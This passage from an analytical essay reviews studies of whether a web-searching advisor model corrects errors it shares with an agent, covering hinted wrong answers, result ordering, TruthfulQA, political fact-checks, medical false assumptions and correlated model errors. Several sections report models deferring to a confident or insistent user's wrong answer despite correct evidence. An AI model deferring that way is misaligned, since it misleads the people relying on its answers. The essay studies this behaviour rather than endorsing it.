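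The hint did not make these models worse at finding the right pages. The first 50 pages Qwen3.5 retrieved with the hint differed from those of an unhinted run no more than two unhinted runs differed from each other. Its queries contained the hinted answer only nine percentage points more often with the hint than without it, compared with 65 points for Luna. The questions probably explain part of this difference, because a BrowseComp-Plus question contains many clues to search for, while the fictional questions contain little besides the name of a work. The models and the retriever also differ, so we can't tell from these two studies whether keyword matching is the main cause of Luna's failure.

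A model can still end up with the agent's error whether or not it finds the correct page. Qwen3.5 gave the hinted answer on ten questions. It had found the correct page for eight of them but opened it for only three. Nemotron gave the hinted answer on 21 questions and hadn't found the correct page for any of them.

### Finding a page is not enough

Giving an advisor more search results may not help it correct many more errors. Pagadala and colleagues raised the number of results per search from 5 to 20 while keeping the wrong hint. The average share of answer pages found rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −5.0 to 6.0. The models opened the answer pages no more often. A standard measure of retrieval can therefore improve while an advisor's r, in the sense of the evidence it actually reads, stays the same.

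Models often failed to open a page containing the answer even when it was the first search result. In a smaller experiment with 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, the researchers put such a page at the top of the model's initial results. Qwen3.5 opened a decisive source in 36 per cent of runs with the wrong hint, and Nemotron did so in 46 per cent. The rates were similar without the hint, so neglecting good pages was a general weakness of these models rather than an effect of the hint. Accuracy rose by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and by 10 for Nemotron, though Nemotron's gain could be due to chance.

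Giving the models the decisive passage directly worked much better. Compared with an irrelevant passage given in the same way, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. This suggests changing the search tool to return the relevant part of each page instead of a preview that the advisor has to click on. However, the tool would have to identify that part itself, whereas in the experiment the researchers had already selected it.

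Nemotron gained less partly because it often failed to finish. In 19 of its 51 runs with the decisive passage, it kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit and then returned nothing, even when asked for a final answer. The scoring program counted a few other runs as failures only because the answer was in bold type. When Nemotron gave an answer the program could read, it was right 21 times out of 26. An advisor that returns nothing leaves the agent's error uncorrected, though it doesn't repeat it.

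### How confidently the wrong answer is stated

An agent usually states its false belief as fact in its plan, as in the plan to wait 24 hours. Pagadala and colleagues tested how such confidence affects four models without search. They gave the models 709 questions and passages that contained the correct answer. The earlier wrong answer appeared as a hedged guess, a confident statement ("The answer is [wrong answer]"), or a claim by a user who was certain and wanted confirmation.

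| Model | Repeated a hedged guess | Repeated a confident answer | Repeated an insistent user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.4% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Nemotron | 7.5% | 27.5% | 49.1% |

Three of the four models almost always abandoned the wrong answer once they had good evidence, but Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73 per cent without a hint to 57 per cent with a confident hint and 40 per cent with an insistent user. The user's insistence also lowered gpt-oss's accuracy, from 95 to 82 per cent, but gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

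The models repeated a confident wrong hint far more often when the evidence was poor. Among responses that committed to an answer, the four models together repeated the wrong answer 82 per cent of the time when the passages were on topic but lacked the correct answer, 53 per cent when they contained part of the evidence, and 9 per cent when they contained the answer. Web coverage is often poor for the questions on which models share errors, so an advisor's search may well return passages that are on topic but lack the answer. The advisor will then tend to repeat the agent's answer, and the agent may take this as confirmation from the web.

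### The first result

The order of search results can mislead models that resist a wrong hint. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Yu made the first page of results always contain one document supporting the wrong answer, one supporting the right answer and one irrelevant document. They changed only which of the two relevant documents came first. The models had three tool calls, enough to search once and open both.

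Putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by between 8 and 66 points. Missing responses left the result for Fable 5 uncertain. MiniMax had the largest increase, followed by Sol at 45.5 points. Opus 5, which the wrong hint had not affected, gave the wrong answer 26 points more often, and the two Sonnet models did so about 15 points more often. When the researchers instead put the full text of all the relevant documents in the prompt, order made a detectable difference only for Qwen3-Next.

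Opus 5 made errors because it didn't read a correct document. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials in which it opened a correct document, and in 43 per cent of the 142 trials in which it didn't. MiniMax gave the wrong answer in 66 per cent of trials even after opening a correct document.

This effect may be specific to short searches. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested "deep research" systems, which run many searches and write a long report, in six combinations of software and model. The systems adopted a false conclusion 66.2 per cent of the time when misleading pages came near the top of the results and 64.5 per cent of the time when they came near the bottom. Order should matter less to a system that reads most of what it finds, but these systems also took in most of the false material. An advisor that has to reply quickly is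 closer to the models with three tool calls.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, timing mattered more than rank. When the misleading material arrived just before the system began writing, the system adopted the false conclusion in 77 to 94 per cent of runs. A likely reason is that it had little research left to do, and so little chance to discover the mistake.

### Telling the model to look for contrary evidence

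Telling the model to search for evidence against its current answer seems an obvious remedy, and some systems build this search into their design. *FVA-RAG* (2025), for example, proposes treating a model's first answer as a draft and searching for evidence that would refute it.

Xiao and Yu tried two instructions on six of their models, all of which had received the wrong hint. The first told the model to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The second told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the wrong hint alone.

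| Model | Accuracy lost to the hint | Search for contrary evidence | Read a source for each candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The first instruction recovered most of the accuracy that Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next had lost because of the hint, and it raised GLM-5's accuracy by more than the hint had lowered it. The second instruction helped less, as we might expect, since it applies only to candidates the model has already seen. If every query contains "Maren Corvane", the model may never come across Dagny Vantiel.

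MiniMax became less accurate with both instructions. With the first, its accuracy fell by 10.5 points even though it opened correcting documents 7 points more often. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points with almost no change in what it opened. A developer who checked only whether the advisor had consulted opposing sources would misjudge both models. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, and it takes little effort to try the instruction on a particular advisor before relying on it.

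Pagadala and colleagues found that telling models to verify their hypothesis gave no consistent benefit. It mostly shifted errors between the hinted answer, other wrong answers and refusals. But the test was small, and the models were given excerpts, so the instruction couldn't change what they found. With Luna and Sol, the instruction seems to have helped by changing what they found.

### Bias or deference

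The harm in the fictional worlds may come more from deference to the user than from biased search. Xiao and Yu say their results are compatible with either explanation. Deference is plausible for Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax, because they read the correct evidence and still agreed with the user. It fits Luna and Sol less well. A model deferring to the user could also have agreed after reading the correcting document, but Sol never did so in the 66 trials in which it opened one.

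An advisor might not defer to another model as it does to a user. In one comparison, Pagadala and colleagues put the same wrong hint in either the user's turn or the assistant's. On average, the speaker made no difference, although Qwen3.5 adopted the hint more often when it came from the user, and Nemotron when it came from the assistant. So the harm is unlikely to disappear just because the wrong answer comes from an agent.

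An advisor's own guess seems to do less harm than one from a user. When Xiao and Yu asked the models to state a hypothesis of their own before searching, accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and the only clear change was an improvement for GLM-5. This result provides little evidence about misconceptions, because the books were invented and the models had no stored beliefs about them to correct.

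The errors in the BrowseComp-Plus study probably reflected weak beliefs too, since models that searched without a hint repeated their earlier wrong answer only 2 or 3 per cent of the time. For errors like these, search seems to restore much of the advisor's independence as long as nobody reminds it of the wrong answer. Neither study tested an advisor that firmly believes a popular misconception, which could write the same biased queries as Luna even without a hint from the agent.

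### Searching before seeing the agent's answer

These results favour letting the advisor search before it sees the agent's answer. We can roughly estimate the benefit from Pagadala and colleagues' figures using Goldman's ratio a/J, the factor by which the advisor's agreement raises the odds that the agent is right. If we treat the hint as the agent's answer, a is the share of cases in which the advisor answers correctly when the agent is right, and J is the share in which it repeats the agent's error when the agent is wrong. In the blind case, the advisor searches without a hint.

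| | Blind search | Agent's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, a | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5, J | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5, a/J | about 15 | 4.6 |
| Nemotron, a | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Nemotron, J | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Nemotron, a/J | about 4 | 1.6 |

If the agent is as likely to be right as wrong, Qwen3.5's agreement after a blind search raises the chance that the agent is right from 50 to about 94 per cent, compared with 82 per cent if Qwen3.5 saw the answer first. For Nemotron, the figures are 81 and 62 per cent. These figures are imprecise because the blind values of J rest on two or three repeated errors in 100 questions, but for both models, agreement is much stronger evidence that the agent is right after a blind search.

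The agent is often right, and an advisor that searches blind loses the help of seeing its correct answer. Correct hints raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points in the fictional worlds, and by 17 and 21 points in the BrowseComp-Plus runs. A blind advisor therefore disagrees more often with an agent that is right. On these difficult questions, its disagreement is also weak evidence that the agent is wrong. For Qwen3.5, it multiplies the odds of an agent error by about 1.4, compared with 1.7 when the advisor has seen the answer.

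The advisor can get some of both benefits by working in two steps. It first receives only the question, searches, and writes down its answer. It then sees the agent's answer and, if the two disagree, searches for evidence against each. It should have some tool calls left for this second step, because the deep research systems readily adopted misleading material that arrived just before they wrote. Answering first may also help, since Jeripity Venkata found that some models resisted a new false source better after answering in an earlier turn, but it could also make the advisor defend a wrong answer.

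No experiment here compares this two-step procedure with showing the agent's answer from the start, but a study of people points in the same direction. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

It is probably also better to withhold the agent's earlier searches from the advisor at first. In a third experiment, Xiao and Yu gave models a history of ten search steps that led to a dead end, and checked whether they then switched to a more productive line of search. Seven models were 4 to 17 points less likely to switch after the dead end than after a neutral history of the same length. Qwen3-Next was 63.5 points less likely, and MiniMax showed no effect. Describing the work as a previous assistant's instead of the model's own made no detectable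 difference. An advisor that receives the agent's whole transcript, as Anthropic's does, sees such a history along with the wrong answer.

A wrong hint made no detectable difference to the accuracy of Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, so a blind search, which hides the hint, would have gained them little in these fictional worlds. For Luna and Sol, it would have prevented a loss of more than 40 points.

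A blind advisor also needs a question that doesn't reveal the agent's belief. This is easy if the user asked a factual question, because the developer can pass it on unchanged. It is harder when the false belief is an unstated assumption in a plan. The missing flatmate's friend only asked for help, and an advisor that sees just that request may never look up the rules on police reports. Something has to pick out the plan's factual assumptions and turn each into a neutral question, such as "When will the police accept a missing-person report?" Asking "Is it true that we have to wait 24 hours?" would reveal the agent's belief.

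## Tests with web search switched on and off

Researchers measure the combined effect of every step in a search by giving a model the same questions with and without web search and comparing the two answers to each question. Some answers go from wrong to right, some from right to wrong, and the rest stay right or wrong.

The most useful figure for shared errors is the percentage of wrong answers that search corrects. Suppose the agent is a model without search and its advisor is the same model with search. If search corrects 65 per cent of the model's errors, the advisor can repeat at most 35 per cent of the agent's errors, so J is at most 0.35. J may be lower, because some answers that stay wrong may be wrong in a different way.

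Ideally, we would know this share for popular misconceptions alone, since average accuracy can rise a lot while the shared errors remain. Running the test without search twice would also help, because models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason. A second run would show how many of the changes have nothing to do with search.

### Two early systems and TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test of popular misconceptions. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law, finance and politics, and larger models at first tended to be less truthful on it. Each answer gets separate scores for truth and informativeness. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so a model can score as truthful by declining to answer.

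Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a simple text browser. The model could search Bing, open pages and save quotations, then use the quotations to write its answer. The largest version answered 75 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, and 54 per cent both truthfully and informatively. Every version of WebGPT scored higher than every version of GPT-3 on both measures. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself.

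WebGPT still sometimes quoted very unreliable sources, and it usually accepted the assumptions in a question. When asked whether making a wish brings success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of search. Nakano and colleagues had trained WebGPT on thousands of human examples and judgements that favoured trustworthy sources, and some of the improvement may come from this training.

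GopherCite, a DeepMind system, did much worse. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained it to back each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a page found through Google. Human raters judged 59.3 per cent of its TruthfulQA answers to be plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.4 per cent to be true. Gopher, the underlying model, gave true answers 31.0 per cent of the time without search.

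Most of that drop occurred because GopherCite nearly always gave informative answers, whereas Gopher more often gave evasive ones. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 21.2 per cent without search to 22.2 per cent with it. Search therefore seems to have done little, on balance, to correct misconceptions.

These figures also mean that at least 37 per cent of GopherCite's answers had a supporting quotation but were not true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and gave a genuine quotation from a page about the company's advertising slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and gave a genuine quotation from a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

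Menick and colleagues also describe a deeper problem with requiring a system to quote its sources. Hardly anyone would write a page denying that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so the system has nothing to quote for the true answer. But many people have debunked the myth that we use only 10 per cent of our brains, and GopherCite found one of their articles and answered correctly. An advisor that must cite a page could have the same difficulty with an obscure error it shares with an agent if nobody has published a correction.

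WebGPT and GopherCite used different underlying models and training, so we can't attribute the gap between them to any one cause. WebGPT also wrote its own queries and could search several times, while GopherCite's software sent the question to Google unchanged. The wording of TruthfulQA questions often suggests the misconception.

*Verifiable by Design* (2024), a later paper that used TruthfulQA, reports that a small Llama 2 model became more truthful after it was trained to quote good sources such as Wikipedia. The model quoted from memory, so this result tells us less about search than the earlier work does.

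*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also notes evidence of contamination, meaning that models have seen TruthfulQA material in training. A model that has memorised the answers has no misconceptions on these questions for search to correct, though it may have misconceptions about other things.

### Facts with a date

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) compared the two conditions more directly, with results from August 2026. Four models answered 783 questions about facts from before their training ended, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996. Each model answered once without search and once with its developer's built-in web search, which allowed up to two searches per question. The prompt did not tell the models to search.

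Another 288 questions were about facts that had changed since training, such as who currently holds an office. For these, Kale also tried a simple alternative to built-in search, in which a program searched Google for every question and the model summarised the titles and extracts of the top two results before answering.

| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, built-in search | Recent facts, built-in search | Recent facts, Google program |
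|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

Kale compared each model's answers with and without search on the older facts for which that model chose to search. The last column is calculated from these counts.

| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Stayed right | Stayed wrong | Share of errors corrected |
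|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 246 | 26 | 218 | 117 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 295 | 33 | 210 | 143 | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 309 | 22 | 215 | 109 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 262 | 28 | 202 | 110 | 70% |

Some of these figures can't be right. GPT-5's accuracy of 75.5 per cent without search implies about 192 errors, but the second table lists 418. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy implies about 211, but the table lists 372. Kale also reports that GPT-5 was right 92.4 per cent of the time when it didn't search, 85.2 per cent after one search and 71.2 per cent after two. It averaged just over one search per question, so its overall accuracy with search should be about 85 per cent at most, not 90.7. Haiku's figures are consistent with each other, and GPT-5 mini's nearly are.

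The main result probably holds despite these problems. The accuracies alone imply that search cut errors by 51 to 68 per cent, even after counting the correct answers it turned wrong. In Haiku's figures, which are more reliable, search corrected 295 of about 459 errors, or 64 per cent. If the agent were Haiku without search and its advisor were Haiku with search, J would be at most 0.36.

The results for recent facts are similar. With search, accuracy ranged from 61 to 71 per cent. A model that relies on its training should get all of these questions wrong, so this is also the share of errors that search corrected.

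These values are close to the J of 0.30 in the invented example of an obscure fact. They are weak evidence about misconceptions, because Kale's questions are about facts that a model never learned well or that have since changed. Few web pages argue for a wrong answer to questions like who is president of Mozambique.

### When models choose to search

On Kale's older facts, Haiku and GPT-5 mini searched more often on questions they got wrong without search than on those they got right. Under the theory, an advisor might have searched less when it shared the agent's error. The two tables together imply that Haiku searched on about 95 per cent of the questions it got wrong without search and 75 per cent of those it got right. For GPT-5 mini, the rates were 97 and 60 per cent. The figures for the two larger models are too inconsistent for this calculation.

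The models seem to have detected their own uncertainty, and without search their stated confidence matched their accuracy fairly well. A model that has learned a popular misconception has no uncertainty about it to detect. Kale's results are therefore evidence that advisors will search for obscure facts, but they don't show what happens when an advisor is confidently wrong.

The models searched for 88 to 94 per cent of the questions about recent facts, even though every question needed a search and many contained phrases such as "as of now". Whenever a model didn't search, it was wrong. If it gave the outdated answer from its training, an agent trained at about the same time would probably give the same one.

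Kale concludes that repeated searches rarely recover from an early failure. On recent facts, Sonnet 4.6 was right 76 per cent of the time after one search but only 27 per cent after two. Haiku was right 67 per cent of the time after one search and 12.5 per cent after two, although it searched twice on only eight questions. The GPT models were right 81 to 84 per cent of the time after one search and 68 to 69 per cent after two. The second search probably didn't cause these drops. A model is more likely to search again when the first search has found nothing useful, so the questions that get two searches are harder.

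Kale also had annotators examine searches that ended in a wrong answer. On older facts, 50 to 60 per cent of these failures began with a poor query, and 23 to 40 per cent with outdated or weak sources. In the remaining 11 to 17 per cent, the model found the right evidence but didn't use it properly. In one case, when asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, the model searched for "OKF CEO", without the year, and named someone who held the post at a different time.

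The Google program may have done better because it searched every time and didn't let the model write the query. It also used a different search system, so we can't be sure that this was the reason. Still, the result suggests that a developer can improve an advisor by searching for the user's original question, at least when the question is neutral and complete.

Search also made the models' stated confidence less reliable. Kale found that the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 8 to 14 percentage points without search, depending on the model, and 17 to 27 with it. Kale attributes this to overconfidence, but that can't be the whole explanation if the reported accuracies are correct. GPT-5 was right 90.7 per cent of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 9.3 points of its 17-point gap. Whatever the cause, an agent shouldn't accept an answer just because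 an advisor that has searched sounds sure of it.

### Political claims that someone has already checked

False political claims are closer to misconceptions, because many people believe and repeat them. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on claims that the fact-checker PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, accounts for both missed and wrongly applied labels, and weights the six labels equally. Without search, ordinary models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3.

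Built-in web search raised the score by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini. The two Gemini models did worse with search than without it. Gemini 2.0 Flash cited a web page in only 14 of more than 6,000 answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking never cited one, so they apparently made little use of search.

The GPT models had favourable conditions because a fact-check of every claim was already online. GPT-4o linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46 per cent of its answers. An advisor can correct a shared error by copying a fact-checker's verdict, but only if someone has already published one.

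In an earlier study, *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, Quelle and Bovet (2023) removed PolitiFact's pages from the search results before testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to DeVerna and colleagues, search still helped the models tell true claims from false ones. But accuracy on the six-point scale ranged from 0 to 86 per cent, depending on the label.

DeVerna and colleagues also gave the models curated evidence. They built a database of about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact articles and supplied the summaries that best matched each claim. On average, this raised the score by 233 per cent. Even the GPT models that could already search the web scored 0.16 and 0.24 higher with the summaries.

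This result overstates the advantage of curated sources in general, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When a model was given six summaries, the right one was among them 98 per cent of the time, so the model only had to recognise it and copy the label. The result does show that models will usually accept an authoritative verdict they are given. DeVerna and colleagues similarly conclude that the main obstacle is access to the right information.

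The results don't include a count of the individual answers that search corrected. Many of the wrong ratings were also only a step or two off on the scale, such as "False" for "Mostly False", which is hardly a misconception.

### When the results are forum posts

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, used the same source of claims but much worse evidence. Their data set, RAGuard, contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that PolitiFact had rated clearly true or clearly false. The models could retrieve passages only from a fixed collection of 16,331 Reddit documents, not from the open web.

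Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each claim using one document at a time. They labelled a document misleading if GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict. About 11 per cent of the documents were misleading in this sense, 16 per cent were helpful and the rest were unrelated. The table shows the accuracy of four of the eight models they tested.

| Model | No documents | Five retrieved documents | Misleading documents only |
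|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

All eight models did worse with retrieved documents than without, even though the prompt warned that the documents might be wrong or irrelevant. Retrieving more documents increased the chance of including a misleading one, from 21 per cent of claims with only the best match to 45 per cent with the top five.

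For the last column, Zeng and colleagues selected documents that had misled GPT-4 and included only claims that had such documents. The low scores therefore show how badly models can do with misleading evidence, not how often ordinary search misleads them. Most models had much smaller losses in the normal retrieval test.

One method designed to handle unreliable search results also failed. It scores the retrieved documents and, if they look weak, searches the wider web. It ran this extra search in 70 per cent of cases. Llama 2's accuracy was 51 per cent without documents and 37 per cent with this method. Zeng and colleagues explain that the extra pages came mainly from general sources such as Wikipedia, which rarely settle a detailed political claim.

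Both political studies tested GPT-4o. The model improved greatly when it could find fact-checks and got slightly worse when it could find only Reddit discussions. The scoring methods differ, so the sizes of these changes aren't comparable, but the quality of the available pages probably explains why they went in opposite directions.

### Patients' false assumptions

In all these tests, the model receives a question or a claim to judge. But an advisor often has to find the false belief first, because the agent has built it into a plan. The test closest to this situation is *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which collects 1,103 medical questions from Reddit in which a doctor corrected the patient's assumptions instead of simply answering.

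In one example, a woman with diabetes has a red, injured toe and asks how to remove a splinter from it. She assumes she can treat the toe at home, but she needs a doctor to examine it. A good reply corrects this assumption and does not explain how to remove the splinter. Sambara and colleagues therefore counted how often a model corrected at least one false assumption and how often it went along with one by giving the requested advice.

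The study tested five models on 100 of the questions, with and without five passages retrieved from a medical collection. In a further test, the models received a list of the false assumptions, taken from the doctor's reply. The arrows show the change when the retrieved passages were added.

| Model | Corrected an assumption | Went along with one | Went along with one, given the list |
|---|---|---|---|
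| GPT-5 | 88% → 75% | 73% → 67% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% → 69% | 60% → 49% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% → 43% | 74% → 52% | 39% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% → 36% | 74% → 43% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% → 67% | 80% → 63% | 49% |

Retrieval made all five models less likely to correct a false assumption, but also less likely to go along with one, so its overall effect on safety isn't clear. With only 100 questions, the smaller changes could be due to chance, but every model moved in the same direction on both measures.

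A likely reason for the missing corrections is that the passages matched the subject of the question, not the assumption behind it. A search for splinters and diabetes may return accurate information about both without addressing whether this patient should stay at home. A search for how to find a missing flatmate could return good advice on whom to call without mentioning the 24-hour rule.

In 92 to 100 per cent of cases, models given the list of assumptions corrected at least one. The list contained the answer, though, and an advisor would have no such list. Telling the models to look for false assumptions themselves had no consistent effect. Opus 4.5 corrected more and GPT-5 slightly fewer. Even with the list, GPT-5 gave the requested advice 60 per cent of the time. An advisor could likewise mention that the police take reports at once but leave the plan to report tomorrow unchanged.

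### Which errors search corrects

Search corrects the largest share of errors on dated and recent facts, where models' beliefs are weak or outdated and one good page can be enough to correct them. It can also help a lot with popular false claims that fact-checkers have covered, but the gain depends heavily on the product. It helps least when the results contain little beyond opinion, or when the false belief is an unstated assumption in a request for something else.

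The evidence on popular misconceptions is the weakest. WebGPT and GopherCite give conflicting evidence, and both are years out of date. None of the newer tests reports how many misconceptions a current model repeats without search but corrects with it. NewsGuard's audits of chatbots on false news claims don't provide this figure either, because they have no matching test with search turned off.

A suitable test would measure J with search on, using only misconceptions that the agent and the advisor share. It would need to include cases where the advisor must find the false belief within a plan, because the results for patients' questions suggest that such cases are harder.

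Curated sources did better than the open web in DeVerna and colleagues' study, where the collection contained a verdict on almost every claim. In *MedRedFlag*, a medical collection without such verdicts made corrections rarer. Coverage of the specific false belief therefore seems to matter more than general reliability. A curated collection also can't help correct an error that its editors never considered.

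A developer could have the advisor check a curated collection first and search the open web if it finds no direct answer.

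## Studies of several models together

The tests with search on and off compare a model with itself, but an agent and its advisor are often different models, and both may be able to search. Studies of several models show how often different models make the same mistakes, and some studies let the models retrieve evidence.

### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards that use multiple-choice questions. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm supplied 71 models and 14,042 questions.

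When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models that erred at random would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the models matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

This measure is one of two factors in J, the chance that the advisor repeats the agent's error:

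**J = P(advisor wrong, given agent wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given both wrong).**

If the advisor is wrong on half of the agent's errors and then picks the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, J is 0.3. A more accurate advisor should be wrong on fewer of the agent's errors, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to agree more often when both are wrong. Their regression for Helm implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies pick the same wrong answer on about 60 per cent of the questions both get wrong, rising to about 74 per cent if each model is one standard deviation more accurate.

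Faulty answer keys may explain part of this rise. When the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer count as sharing an error, and such questions make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes of stronger models.

Agreement can be even higher in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, although some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. The paper recommends better models or answers grounded in sources, since adding models to the vote did not help.

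### Forecasts and rough estimates

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model estimated the probability of "yes", and its error was this probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, but the correlation was 0.78 after removing the questions where this seemed most likely.

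Spiro concludes that the three models work almost as a single forecaster. The correlation between their errors can't establish this, because an unpredictable outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. If one forecaster always answers 40 per cent and another always answers 60 per cent, their errors have a correlation of exactly 1, even though neither forecast depends on the question. Testing for independence in the sense used here would require the correlation among questions with the same outcome.

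The direction of the errors is better evidence of a common bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro also compared the models' bias in five subject areas with that of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release, and found a correlation of 0.87. With only five areas, the correlation could be due to chance. If it isn't, the models probably learned the bias from human writing, and a search would return more of the same writing.

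In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) studied numerical estimates, where the size of an error matters as well as its direction. They asked 15 open-weight models 529 questions that call for a rough calculation and measured the errors in powers of ten. For each model and question, they averaged the errors over about 350 answers, which removes most of the random variation. These averages had a correlation of 0.83 across the 105 pairs of models.

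A few questions with enormous or tiny answers inflate that figure. Measures that limit their influence give 0.64 to 0.67. All 15 models also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but correlations were still 0.60 to 0.69 after removing this trend.

An agent and an advisor usually give one answer each, so the correlation between single answers is more relevant. It was 0.59 for answers from two different models and 0.91 for two answers from the same model. If N answers have a correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces squared error as much as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers. Averaging two answers is therefore equivalent to averaging about 1.26 independent answers if they come from different models, and about 1.05 if they come from the same model.

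Fortuna and Bertalanič also checked for faulty answer keys. They flagged 29 questions on which the models agreed with each other but not with the key. Four had a value that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 changed the models' average shared error by only about 5 per cent, so faulty keys were not the main cause of that error.

### Choosing an advisor from another company

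Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company were more likely to share a wrong answer, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on HELM. Fortuna and Bertalanič found almost no such effect. Pairs from the same model family had an average correlation of 0.833, compared with 0.825 for other pairs, a difference that could easily be chance.

The two results are compatible. An effect of a few points is hard to detect in 105 pairs of models, but easier in the more than 60,000 pairs that 349 models make. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and in that test the effect of a shared company was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They also held the models' accuracy constant, while Fortuna and Bertalanič compared plain averages.

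The tasks also differ. Related models may favour the same wrong option in a multiple-choice test because they learned the same detail. When making rough estimates, all the models make similar errors for reasons that have little to do with family, such as a tendency towards middling quantities. Release date may matter more than family, since models of the same generation had a correlation of 0.871, compared with 0.824 for the rest.

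For a developer, switching to another company's advisor is worth trying, but it will probably remove only a small part of the shared errors, and the benefit depends on the task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between the models in which problems they got right. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between the errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models when they guessed coefficients in statistical models. That result covers only 34 coefficients, and the correlations fell on the real data sets after the researchers removed one mistake the models shared, confusing a variable's overall association with its association when the other variables are held fixed.

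The three main studies do not seem to have used search. Kim and colleagues used leaderboard answers, Spiro gave models a question's title and background, and Fortuna and Bertalanič mention retrieval as a remedy but did not test it. Their correlations therefore describe the shared errors that search is meant to correct.

### Retrieval and the diversity of claims

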